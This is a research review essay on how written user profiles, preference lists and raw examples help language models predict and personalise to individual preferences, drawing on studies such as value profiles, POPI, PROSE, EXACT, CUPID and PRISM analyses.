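*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a written description can predict a person's judgements. One model read some of a person's past ratings and described the values that might explain them. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, read the description and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half.

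The paper describes a value profile as free text, but its prompt asks for "a bulleted list of values or beliefs". One profile for people who judged whether conversations were toxic includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Focus on intent rather than impact". The second model reads the whole list and makes one prediction, without scoring each line separately. The results therefore support reading a profile as a whole, but they don't show that paragraphs work, because the profiles were written as lists.

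The table compares predictions based on different information about each person. The profiles are the ones Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote, and the last column gives the results with the largest number of raw examples.

| What people judged | No information | Demographics | Written profile | Raw examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion questions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
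| Toxic conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Moral questions | 59.2% | not available | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| UK opinion questions | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Chatbot responses | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

The comparison between profiles and raw examples is well controlled. Both come from the same ratings, and the same kind of model, trained the same way, uses each to predict the same held-out ratings. The comparison therefore shows how much predictive accuracy a system loses when it replaces the raw examples with a written profile.

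Sorensen and colleagues measure this loss with log loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. Lower is better. For US opinions, the loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with raw examples. The profile therefore kept

(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 74%

of the useful information in the examples. For hate speech it kept 76% and for toxic conversations 71%. The figure for moral questions was 94%, but each "person" in that dataset is a single value, right or duty, which is much easier to summarise than someone with several preferences.

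The chatbot responses come from PRISM and are the closest to the choices Ines makes. Here the profile raised accuracy by only 3.8 points over no information, and each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points. The profile appears to beat the raw examples, but this is probably noise because the examples barely helped. The task was also difficult because the researchers paired each chosen response with the one the same person had rated next highest, so the two were often close in quality. The 60.4% is therefore not comparable with the roughly 66% that EXACT, the method that picks three attributes, reached on other PRISM comparisons.

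Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the profile. For toxic conversations, it was 75.7% with profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 69.9% with profiles by Gemma 2 27B, although both models had the same prompt and evidence. The Gemma result was worse than using no profile. If one model wrote the lists and another wrote the paragraphs, a researcher could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of form.

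A profile can also predict well without containing much information about the individual. The researchers picked eight profiles for each dataset and assigned each person to the one that best fitted their past ratings. On US opinions, these shared profiles were 60.8% accurate, against 60.3% for individual ones, and on toxic conversations they were 76.9% accurate, against 75.7%. Most people in those two datasets seem to fall into a few broad groups. On moral questions, eight profiles were far too few, and accuracy fell from 77.3% with individual profiles to 65.8% with shared ones.

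### Examples can add more than a change of form

Some preferences are hard to put into words. One dataset in the value-profile study included short explanations people wrote for their opinions. Raw examples helped a model predict the wording of a person's other explanations, but written profiles did not help significantly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the examples also show style that a list of values leaves out, such as always starting with the same phrase. They also note that the dataset was small.

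PREDICT's results show the same difference between describing a style and showing it. On the 0–100 scale, the model scored 81 for summaries when given only the user's past texts, and 72 when given the split statements. All of the simulated users in that task wanted a particular format, and a preference like "write in the style of a screenplay" is easier to infer from a screenplay than from several remarks about the style. For emails, where tone mattered more, both approaches scored about 75.

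Combining past texts with statements raised the scores to 89 for summaries and 93 for emails, 17 to 18 points higher than with statements alone. Splitting the statements had changed the scores by no more than a point. If a system can keep a few of Ines's emails with her list, that will probably help more than rewriting the list as a paragraph.

### POPI trains the summary

A language model rarely writes the most useful summary of a user that it could. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write summaries that help another model favour the responses a user prefers. The small model writes several summaries of each user. The researchers measure how much each one helps the other model distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one, then use reinforcement learning to make the small model more likely to write the more helpful kinds of summary.

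The test used three sets of simulated preferences. In the first, users differed in how positive and how concise they wanted reviews to be. In the second, they needed explanations at one of five levels of education. The third involved role-play with many more complex personas. The system had only four comparisons per user for the first two sets and eight for role-play.

| What the model read about the user | Reviews | Explanations | Role-play |
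|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparisons | 51.1% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| Summary by the untrained model | 51.9% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Summary by the trained model | 91.8% | 71.5% | 54.8% |

In these percentages, a prediction counts as correct if the summary increases the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If this difference rises from −10 without the summary to −4 with it, the prediction counts as correct even though the model still finds the rejected response more likely. A model with no information about the user scores 50% by definition.

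Training the writer raised accuracy by 40 points for reviews and 16 for explanations, but by only 1.5 for role-play, perhaps because the number of kinds of user differed. If every user needs explanations at one of five levels, the model can learn to recognise the level and describe it effectively. This is harder when personas vary in many ways.

These gains are much larger than any difference between split and compound preferences in PREDICT. Training would probably make either a list or a summary beat an untrained version of the other, so such a comparison would be weak evidence about which form predicts better.

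The trained summaries were also shorter, averaging 53 tokens for explanations, against 536 for the untrained summaries and 3,175 for the raw comparisons. Being shorter did not reduce accuracy here, so length is a poor guide to how much useful information a profile contains. Controlling for length is still worthwhile when comparing separate statements with a paragraph, because a longer profile has more room for both useful details and mistakes.

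POPI's developers call these texts summaries, but the published examples are bulleted lists. The summary for an elementary school child includes "Basic examples and analogies" and "Informal, conversational tone" on separate lines. These lines are close to attribute-level statements, although the model that uses them reads them all at once. They are not always clear. For example, a summary for an older child includes "Basic technical accuracy, but may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy".

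The training does not show that bullet points work better than prose. It rewards any summary that helps, whatever its form, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from its original way of writing. If the model usually wrote bullet points before training, it would tend to keep using them.

### The best form may depend on the reader

Chen and colleagues also gave their summaries to eight other models, which wrote explanations for each user. GPT-4o then compared each explanation with the same model's default one and picked the one that better suited the user. On average, explanations based on the trained 3B model's summaries won 71% of the time, compared with 63% for those based on raw comparisons and 56% for those based on untrained summaries. Explanations based on untrained summaries from a much larger 90B model won 64% of the time.

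The averages hide large differences between readers:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Raw comparisons | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 71% |

The smallest model did much worse with raw comparisons than with no information, while DeepSeek-R1 did better with them than with a summary. A capable model can infer what four comparisons have in common, and may pick up something the summary left out. The tested models are now old, so current ones may need the summary even less. Similarly, a weaker model might need a list of short, separate instructions, while a stronger one could use a connected paragraph.

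### What a modified SynthesizeMe can show

Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe is a more natural example of the persona approach, since it infers a persona from a user's comparisons and gives that persona to a judge model. *Personalized RewardBench* includes results for a modified version, and at first they seem to count against personas. The table shows the modified version's accuracy with and without the persona, for two sizes of Llama model.

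| Subject | 3B, without | 3B, with | 8B, without | 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 67.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Lifestyle | 70.1% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Society and culture | 70.0% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |

The persona lowered accuracy by about two points for the smaller model and made little difference for the larger one. But the modifications removed most of what makes SynthesizeMe distinctive. The benchmark has only one question per user, so there were no past comparisons to infer a persona from. For the training data, another language model summarised each user's questions instead. The scoring model received the persona as an embedding rather than as text.

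These results therefore cover only one way to turn a persona into numbers. They don't show that a judge would do better after reading a list of statements about the user than after reading a paragraph.

### Scores on fixed dimensions against a written summary

Another POPI experiment comes close to changing only the form of the preference descriptions, although Chen and colleagues designed it for a different purpose. It uses AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions that describes each user's preferences along 90 predefined dimensions. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B either these descriptions or summaries of them written by an untrained model.

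The evidence, the reader and the held-out comparisons were the same for both kinds of text. The lengths were similar, at 118 to 260 tokens for the descriptions by dimension and 186 to 258 for the summaries. The researchers ran the comparison before and after training the reader on each kind of text. Accuracy means the same as in POPI's other tests.

| Evidence about the user | Dimensions, untrained reader | Summary, untrained reader | Dimensions, trained reader | Summary, trained reader |
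|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 52.0% | 52.7% | 74.4% | 70.6% |
| Demographics | 54.9% | 55.8% | 87.9% | 84.2% |
| Past comparisons | 49.8% | 50.6% | 59.8% | 58.9% |
| The user's own posts | 51.2% | 50.9% | 58.8% | 58.5% |

With the untrained reader, the written summary gave higher accuracy in three of the four cases, by less than a point each time. With the trained reader, the dimensions gave higher accuracy in all four, by almost four points in two of them. They still did when the summary writer was trained as well. The trained writer's summaries were much shorter, at 73 to 91 tokens, but accuracy with them was about the same as with the untrained writer's summaries or slightly lower.

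A likely reason is that the dimensions are the same for everyone, so a trained reader can learn what each one means for a user's choices, while the wording of summaries varies. A summary can also lose details from the original description but can't add reliable ones. This supports using a fixed set of attributes when a developer can train the reader. It would not apply to an assistant that uses an existing model and lets each user have different statements.

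The experiment shows that training the reader can change which form works better, even when the evidence and the test stay the same. It does not test lists against paragraphs, because a position on a dimension is not a written statement and the researchers did not require the summaries to be connected prose.

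## What is lost when a preference is split into parts?

Splitting a preference can lose the overall style the parts belong to, the situations in which each part applies, and the effect of one part on the value of another. PREDICT's comparison of split and compound preferences was unlikely to detect these losses, because each simulated user wanted the same few, largely unrelated things in every text.

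### A style is more than its visible signs

One phrase can name a style with dozens of features, many of which a list may miss. For example, Ines's clipped email to Tom ("bike's ready", "Open till six") led to three statements about her preferences: keep emails brief, use an informal tone and leave out pleasantries. A model could follow all three and still write "Your bike's ready now. We'll be open until six." The instruction "Write like a text message" would get closer, because the model has already learned that people drop words in text messages.

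PROSE, which infers preferences from a user's own texts, can split one preference into parts. One simulated user wanted summaries "in the style of a tweet". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues read the logs and found that models often failed to identify such a style and instead wrote several hints that each covered part of it, such as "use emojis for emphasis" and "use 1-2 specific hashtags". For this user, showing the model past texts worked better than giving it PROSE's description. The description worked better for a user who wanted to be "sharply critical", perhaps because one harsh review doesn't show whether the reviewer is always harsh or the paper was bad.

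The table compares the two approaches across all users and four models, on the same 0–100 scale as before.

| What the model read | Summaries | Emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE's description | 71 | 75 | 73 |
| The user's past texts | 87 | 80 | 84 |
| Both | 87 | 90 | 88 |

As with PREDICT, past texts had their biggest advantage over the description for summaries. Adding the description to past texts did not improve summaries, but it raised the score for emails by 10 points. The gap between past texts and the description also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, the description scored 1.35 and past texts scored 1.32 on the original scale from −2 to +2. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-4o scored 7.8 points higher with both than with the description alone, and 8.9 points higher than with past texts alone.

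The list format only partly explains why the style was lost. The true preferences were also lists of separate components, but one component named the tweet style, and models that received them scored close to the maximum. A list can therefore preserve a style if one of its statements names it. The style can be lost when a system writes or splits the list, as when "write a tweet with emojis and alliterations" becomes "use emojis" and "use alliterations", which drops "tweet", the most informative word. A splitting prompt could require the model to keep any named genre as a separate statement, and the system could store one or two of the user's texts to capture what the statements still miss.

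### Preferences that change with the situation

A statement such as "Keep the response under 150 words" can also be true of a person's preferences in one situation and false in another. For this reason, EXACT keeps a separate set of three attributes for each earlier question to explain the choice made there. Yu and colleagues describe people whose choices seem to reverse. One person preferred a neutral summary of a post about wedding invitations, but a fuller narrative for a post about an insurance claim. Another liked being asked what kind of poem to write about a white cat, but when the subject was eating meat, preferred information to an offer of more detail.

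These examples are suggestive but weak evidence. In one case study, all ten of a user's test questions drew on two earlier questions, one with the attributes "Formal, Concise, Principled" and the other with "Concise, Emotion, Base". Yu and colleagues interpret this as the user's preferences changing between topics, but a user with constant tastes would often get different sets too, because EXACT fits each set to a single choice and has 11,480 sets to pick from. A better test would check whether attributes inferred from some choices on a topic predict other choices on that topic better than attributes inferred from other topics do.

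Their theoretical argument explains why real differences between topics would matter. Suppose Ines wants about 100 words for business questions and 280 for repairs, and 80% of her questions are about business. Her overall average is 136 words, which is 36 too many for business and 144 too few for repairs. A thousand more choices would measure that average more precisely but would not bring it closer to what she wants in either case. In general, if a system pools all topics, its expected squared error for topic j is

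error = ‖μ̄ − μⱼ‖² + V/m

where μⱼ is the true average for the topic, μ̄ is the average over all the user's topics, V is the typical scatter within a topic and m is the number of examples. More data shrinks only the second term. A separate average for the topic has no such permanent error, apart from a small allowance for assigning a question to the wrong topic, but it has fewer examples to work with.

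Pooling can therefore give more accurate estimates when topics differ little and data is scarce. Suppose Ines wants 100 words for business and 120 for repairs, and the system has eight observations about business and two about repairs. The expected pooled average is 104 words, which is 16 too few for repairs. If single observations vary with a standard deviation of 40 words, the expected squared error for repairs is 16² + 1,600/10 = 416 with pooling and 1,600/2 = 800 without it.

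The theorem is a limited defence of EXACT because it uses the position of a user's questions in an embedding as a stand-in for what the user wants, which assumes that preferences follow topics. It also averages all the examples on a topic, whereas EXACT copies the attributes from the single most similar question and so doesn't average out noise.

In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, reusing attributes from the most similar question was 60.8% to 66.0% accurate, depending on the model. Using one "global" set of attributes for every question was 54.2% to 57.4% accurate. But the global set was the one that scored highest on any single earlier question, not the one that best explained all of the user's choices together. Drift, which combines a user's choices into one set of weights, scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than this global set on the same data, despite using a smaller scoring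 model. The experiment therefore does not show how well a good pooled profile would do.

### Conditions other than topic

Matching preferences to a request by topic can miss the condition that determines which preference applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants help with a paper that should emphasise classical methods if one colleague is involved and computational methods if another is. The two requests may be nearly identical apart from the colleague's name.

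The CUPID benchmark contains 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight conversations. Ten models, now dated, had to infer which preference applied to a new request. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored an F1 of 55.8 with all eight conversations and 76.3 with only those that revealed the relevant preference. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from using a preference from the wrong context. Eight of the ten models did somewhat worse when the history included an opposite preference for another context.

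A remedy is to write the condition into the statement. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested assistants on simulated users whose profiles average 43 rules, each with a condition and an action. The profile of one such user, a software engineer, includes these:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Giving a final answer | Put the answer first, then explain |
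| Teaching a new concept | Build intuition before the formal definition |
| The user says "quick question" | Use three sentences or fewer |
| The topic involves complex mathematics | Derive the result step by step |

The conditions allow all four actions to be true of the same person. Without them, the first two would contradict each other, and so would the last two.

A single message can still meet the conditions of two conflicting rules. If the engineer writes "Quick question: why does this proof work?", both the rule about brevity and the one about derivations apply. The profile puts rules that might conflict into 15 groups and gives most rules cue words to help choose between them, but someone still has to decide which rule to follow.

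Conditional statements also need more evidence, because ten attributes in five situations make 50 possible preferences instead of ten. *EpiPersona* (2026) limits this growth with a prompt that classifies personality, values and social role as stable, and only style and immediate purpose as dependent on context. This seems a sensible starting point, although the example of the researcher in *CUPID* shows that a preference about content can also change with context.

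### Following a condition while writing

A condition helps only if the model follows it. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) studied preferences that suit some tasks and not others. One of its tests was *BenchPreS* (2026), which has a model write a message to a particular recipient with the user's stored preferences in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to judge suitability. But when it only had to write the message, it used them anyway, and a judge model rated their presence at 9.44 out of 10.

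Asking Gemma to list its decisions before writing lowered that rating to 1.83, but its rating for following the suitable preferences also fell, from 8.23 to 6.81. Another model, Ministral 3 8B, rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences, but only 19% when told it would also have to write the message. Jang and colleagues found that the model could still largely distinguish the two kinds of preference, but the prospect of writing an answer shifted its decisions towards using them.

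A system could decide in a separate call which statements apply, then give the writing model only those. This is easier with a list than with a persona paragraph, which the system would have to rewrite for each request. The system could also decide how much weight to give each statement. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has a model decide whether each preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it.

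A model can also fail in the opposite way, by not following a relevant preference it has, and filtering would not fix this. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems and found that they often recalled a preference accurately when asked about it but performed poorly when they had to act on it.

### When one preference changes the value of another

Suppose Ines enjoys a joke in a short answer but finds one tiresome in a long answer. Her scores for four otherwise identical responses might be:

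| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1 | 2 |
| Long answer | 0 | −1 |

No weighted sum of "short" and "contains a joke" can produce this table. In a sum, a joke changes the score by the same amount whatever the length, but here it adds one point to a short answer and subtracts one from a long answer. If Ines has made equal numbers of choices about jokes in short and long answers, the best single weight for jokes is zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 50% chance that she picks the version with the joke, as if she were indifferent, but the true figures are 73% for short answers and 27% for long ones.

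To fix this, the sum needs a term for the combination. If s is 1 for a short answer and j is 1 for an answer with a joke, and both are otherwise 0, then

score = s − j + 2sj

gives all four values in the table. In words, one conditional statement does the same work: "Include a joke if the answer is short, but not if it is long." A judge model that reads the whole list at once doesn't have to add up separate scores, but it still needs this statement. "Keep answers short" and "Include jokes" do not tell it that jokes are unwelcome in long answers.

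A system can't test every combination of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and EXACT's list of 42 forms 861, while a user may have made only 20 choices. The system would have to consider only the few combinations that seem plausible or that would explain choices the current list predicts incorrectly. To test whether a preference about jokes depends on length, it could ask the user to compare a short answer with and without a joke, then a long answer with and without one. If the preference reverses, the statement about jokes needs a condition. A second pair of each kind would help rule out a careless choice.

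There is little evidence on how common such combinations are. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested whether the effect of diverse citations in a research answer depended on the answer's length. The dependence was significant in only one of ten statistical models, a model of a Llama judge's choices. Neither of the two models of human choices showed it. This suggests that simple sums are often adequate, but the study tested one pair of attributes and combined the choices of many people. If some people like jokes only in short answers and others only in long ones, the two patterns can cancel out.

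Two attributes interact when the same person values one differently as the other changes. Disagreement between people is not evidence of an interaction. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges agreed that one response was more qualified and the other more direct, yet two preferred the first and five the second. Different weights for caution and directness are enough to explain this split.

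### How many statements to show

Conditions and combinations make the list longer, but the model doesn't have to read all of it for every request. Yu and colleagues tested EXACT with one, three, five and ten attributes per question. Accuracy generally improved up to about five and then levelled off. With Llama it peaked at around five, while with Qwen it was nearly flat, with a small gain at ten. The researchers suggest that further attributes were redundant or mildly conflicting, and that the prompt did not show which ones mattered most. Five is a rough guide to how many attributes to show the model at once, not how many to store. But EXACT's attributes are single words such as "Direct", so the best number could differ for full sentences.

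Hao and colleagues compared several ways to use a much larger store. Each assistant worked on mathematics and programming tasks with 60 simulated users, for 60 sessions per user. An assistant failed by timeout if it did not complete the task within ten turns.

| What the assistant remembered | Tasks completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 54.3% | 29.2% |
| All extracted rules | 50.9% | 33.4% |
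| Rules relevant to the request | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| Relevant rules, re-ranked using the user's reactions | 55.2% | 26.4% |
| A written summary of each session | 54.4% | 28.8% |

Showing the assistant every rule worked worse than giving it no memory at all. Choosing rules by their relevance to the request also did worse than no memory, and it caused the most timeouts. When rules conflicted, the assistant asked needless questions, or tried to satisfy every rule at once and lost focus. Learning from the user's reactions which rules to favour raised success to slightly above the level without memory. Its clearer benefit was that users had to write about 17% less text.

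The poor results do not necessarily count against conditional statements. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that often treated the structured rules as background data instead of following them. It followed summaries in ordinary language more readily, and the benchmark's prompt suited such summaries. Also, only 38% of the preferences the extractor produced in a separate test were correct. A stronger model might do better with the same rules, and any model would probably do better with "When the user asks a quick question, answer in three sentences or fewer" than with a database entry.

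### The order of the statements

The order of a list of preferences affects how a language model performs. While developing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried sorting the preference components by length before merging them into a description. Performance was on average 11% lower than when the components stayed in the order the model had written them. If that means 11 points on their usual 0–100 scale, the drop was about six times the 1.7 points gained from the consistency check.

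They attribute the drop to models' sensitivity to the order of lists and the value of leaving a description in the model's "own words". Alternatively, the model may have put the most important preferences first or kept related ones together, and sorting destroyed that information. They mention the result only briefly and do not compare other orders, so the result doesn't show which order is best. A system that lets users rearrange or delete statements should at least check that reordering alone doesn't make its responses worse.

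### Finding the relevant statements

*Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of what good selection could achieve. It presents PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 preference statements on 20 subjects, each labelled with a Big Five personality trait, such as high openness or low extraversion. A model reads some statements and then picks which of four options suits the user. No statement gives the answer directly, so the model has to generalise from, say, a taste for unusual food to a choice of holiday.

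| Preferences in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.75% |
| Five with mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five that share the question's trait | 63.00% |
| The same five, plus two with other traits | 61.75% |
| Five that share the question's trait, with trait labels | 76.00% |
| Five found by an untrained search model | 30.25% |
| Five found by a search model trained to match traits | 43.00% |

Selecting the relevant preferences raised accuracy from 29% to 63%. Reaching the 76% highlighted in the paper's abstract also required a correct trait label on each statement. Both 63% and 76% are upper limits, because the researchers took each question's trait from the dataset's annotations. They had also kept only questions where the right option alone clearly showed that trait, so choosing statements by trait strongly hinted at the answer. Without the annotations, automatic search reached only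 30% to 43%. The model was Gemma 3 4B, and a larger one might need less help.

The labels restored some of what splitting had removed. "High openness" describes what five statements about food, films and travel have in common, as a persona paragraph might. But the labels were no substitute for the statements. In another version of the test, which also labelled the answer options, accuracy was 57.25% with the statements and 37.75% with the labels alone.

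Adding two irrelevant preferences lowered the score by only 1.25 points, which is within the margin of error. For a short list, leaving out the relevant statements seems to do far more harm than including a couple of irrelevant ones.

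## Do the attributes people name match what they reward?

The attributes people name only partly match what they reward. People who say an attribute matters to them tend to favour models that others consider strong on it. But their views on broad qualities such as helpfulness are a poor guide to which features of a response they will rate highly. Specific requests, such as for shorter answers, are a better guide.

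A user can agree with a clear statement that doesn't predict her choices. For example, Ines might approve "Keep the response under 150 words" in her profile, then keep picking responses of 250 words. A system that treated her approval as proof of what she prefers would keep shortening answers she would have preferred at full length.

### Why people misreport their reasons

Psychologists have long compared the weights people say they give to different attributes with the weights their judgements imply. A researcher asks someone to rate many cases that differ in several attributes, uses regression to estimate how much each attribute affected the ratings, and then asks the person how much each one mattered. The two sets of weights match only partly. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein discussed such comparisons in 1971.

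In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked for a reason, people often rely on a theory about what should have mattered. Their answer is correct if the theory is correct, but it tends to miss causes that aren't obvious. Someone who preferred a response partly for its bullet points may sincerely say that she chose it because it was helpful.

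A mismatch may have causes other than poor self-knowledge. People may judge inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured something other than what people meant by "helpful". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tries to tell these explanations apart using PRISM, the public dataset also used to test Drift and EXACT.

### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

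Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated from 0 to 100 how important attributes of AI responses were to them. Each then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed seven of the stated priorities and 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 people.

They measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were meant to match the seven attributes in the survey, and the survey had not mentioned the other five. For some of these features, the table shows how many rating points, out of 100, went with an increase of one standard deviation. These figures compare answers to the same message and control for the other features, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen.

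| Feature of the response | Matching attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. To find out whether stated priorities also made a difference, the researchers let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

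weight of attribute k for person i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here βₖ is the average weight, and Sᵢₖ is how highly the person ranks the attribute compared with her other priorities, in standard deviations. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive. Averaged over the seven attributes, it was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. The evidence was strongest for helpfulness. People who ranked it higher seemed to reward relevance more, but in the main analysis this result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven attributes.

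The survey answers also barely distinguished one person from another. Average importance was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 87 for good writing. A profile containing "Be factual" describes almost everyone, much like the generic statements PARL produced when its training rewarded only a good fit to the user.

### Helpful according to whom?

The measures of the seven attributes were crude. The one for factual accuracy counted numbers and capitalised words, and the one for safety counted phrases such as "seek professional help". Neither was closely related to what participants perceived. When participants rated their favourite response on each attribute, the count of numbers and capitalised words had a standardised association of only 0.01 with how factual they thought the response was. For length, the association was 0.09.

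The researchers therefore measured the attributes in two other ways. The first combined all 12 text features, each weighted by how well it predicted people's perceptions. The second was based on other participants' ratings of the model that wrote the response, rather than on the text.

| Measure of the attribute | Average effect of stated priority (γ) |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | 0.08 |
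| Weighted combination of 12 text features | 0.42 |
| Other people's perception of the model | 0.93 |

People who said they cared about factual accuracy, for example, gave higher ratings to models that others found factual. This effect went beyond a general preference for better models. The average effect disappeared (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, and an effect of 0.29 remained after they removed each model's overall perceived quality.

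The advantage of the perception measure is still hard to interpret. The measure averages many people's ratings, which makes it less noisy than a feature of a single text. It also describes a whole model rather than the individual response. Models that scored well on one attribute also tended to score well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92.

Most plausibly, people do reward what "Be factual" describes, but a system can apply the statement only if it evaluates responses roughly as they do. A judge model might do this far better than a count of capitalised words. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did not test a judge model, so their result of 0.09 does not show that judge models would fail with abstract statements.

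### Requests about length

Participants also left comments after each conversation, in which some asked for shorter or longer answers. The researchers used word patterns to find these requests, then checked whether the requests predicted how the same person rated responses in later conversations.

The predicted weight on length was 3.5 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation than for someone who had never asked. The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about that weight. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the patterns they used to find these requests missed around four-fifths of those a human coder found. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that something people say in their own words predicts what they later reward.

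If a participant asked for shorter answers in half of her earlier conversations and never for longer ones, her expected weight on length would fall by about 1.75, from roughly 5.6 to 3.8. She would reward length less than other people do, but she would still tend to rate the longer of two responses higher. A system that recorded her comments as "Prefers the shorter response" would therefore often predict the wrong choice. A length limit based on the answers she complained about would match what she said more closely.

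### Concrete wording is easier to test

A word count shows that Ines went against "Keep the response under 150 words" when she chose a 280-word answer about the brake cable. No choice of hers would contradict "Be helpful" so clearly, because a judge model can describe whichever response she picks as the more helpful one.

Abstract statements can also introduce preferences the user does not have. PRISM participants saw longer responses as more factual and informative, and other researchers have found that judge models favour long responses too. If Ines's list contained both "Be informative" and "Keep the response under 150 words", a judge might reward length under the first and penalise it under the second.

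Asking users why they chose a response has the same problem. In PRISM, the reasons people gave were much more strongly associated with how they perceived the response on the attribute they named (a standardised association of 0.55) than with measurable features (all below 0.05). "I chose it because it was helpful" may be an honest report of an impression, but it does not show which of the 31 possible explanations for Ines's choice about the van is correct. Then asking what made the response helpful might produce a more usable answer, such as "It gave every step, with the torques".

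A statement that is easy to check can still be false, and so far only requests about length have shown a clear link with later ratings. People who mentioned formatting seemed to put more weight on lists and headings, but that result was too uncertain to rely on. PRISM also can't be used to test Ines's limit of "under 150 words", because a typical response in it already meets that limit. Its models were instructed to stay under 50 words, and the median response had 57.

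### Real differences, but little predictive gain

People differed consistently in what they rewarded, most of all in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, all else being equal.

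Six conversations are too few to identify those people reliably. The weight varied as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people really differed by the estimated amount gave 0.04 for length, so a low correlation is expected with so little data. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test needs to be, suggests that each estimate would need roughly 60 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5.

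A pooled model, which treats everyone alike, put 65.8% of pairs of responses in the right order. When the researchers added different kinds of information about the person, predictions improved very little.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
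| Stated priorities, applied to perceptions of each model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments on length and formatting from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

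The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points. Replacing the simple pooled model with one that combines many small decision trees gained more than eight times as much.

The 0.13-point gain is an average over all participants, but at most 31% of them made a detectable request about length. If the whole gain came from that group, their average gain would be about 0.4 points, which is still small.

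The result for written wishes is weak evidence about preference statements, because the researchers measured only how similar each response was in meaning to what the person had written. Even a long response about brevity would score well for someone who asked for brevity. A judge model that read the wishes and applied them might have done better.

### Why EXACT reported so much more

On the same dataset, EXACT scored 66.4% with Qwen2.5-7B by reusing attributes inferred from a similar past question, while a prompt containing the user's past choices scored 54.8%. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

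The choice of baseline probably explains the most. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained the same Qwen model on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model ordered 64.0% of their pairs correctly without any information about them. That is only 2.4 points below EXACT and over nine points above the baseline in the EXACT paper. The test pairs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of EXACT's gain could come from learning what most people like. That would still be useful, since EXACT does not train a model, but it would not be personalisation. Giving each user the attributes inferred for someone else would show how much of the gain is personal.

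Chen, Zheng and Zhu also held out whole conversations, whereas EXACT split its data by pair, so the same question could appear in both inference and testing. Suppose a question supplies three pairs, each comparing the user's favourite response with one of the other three. If 80% of pairs are used for inference, a test pair has a 96% chance of sharing its question and winning response with at least one inference pair.

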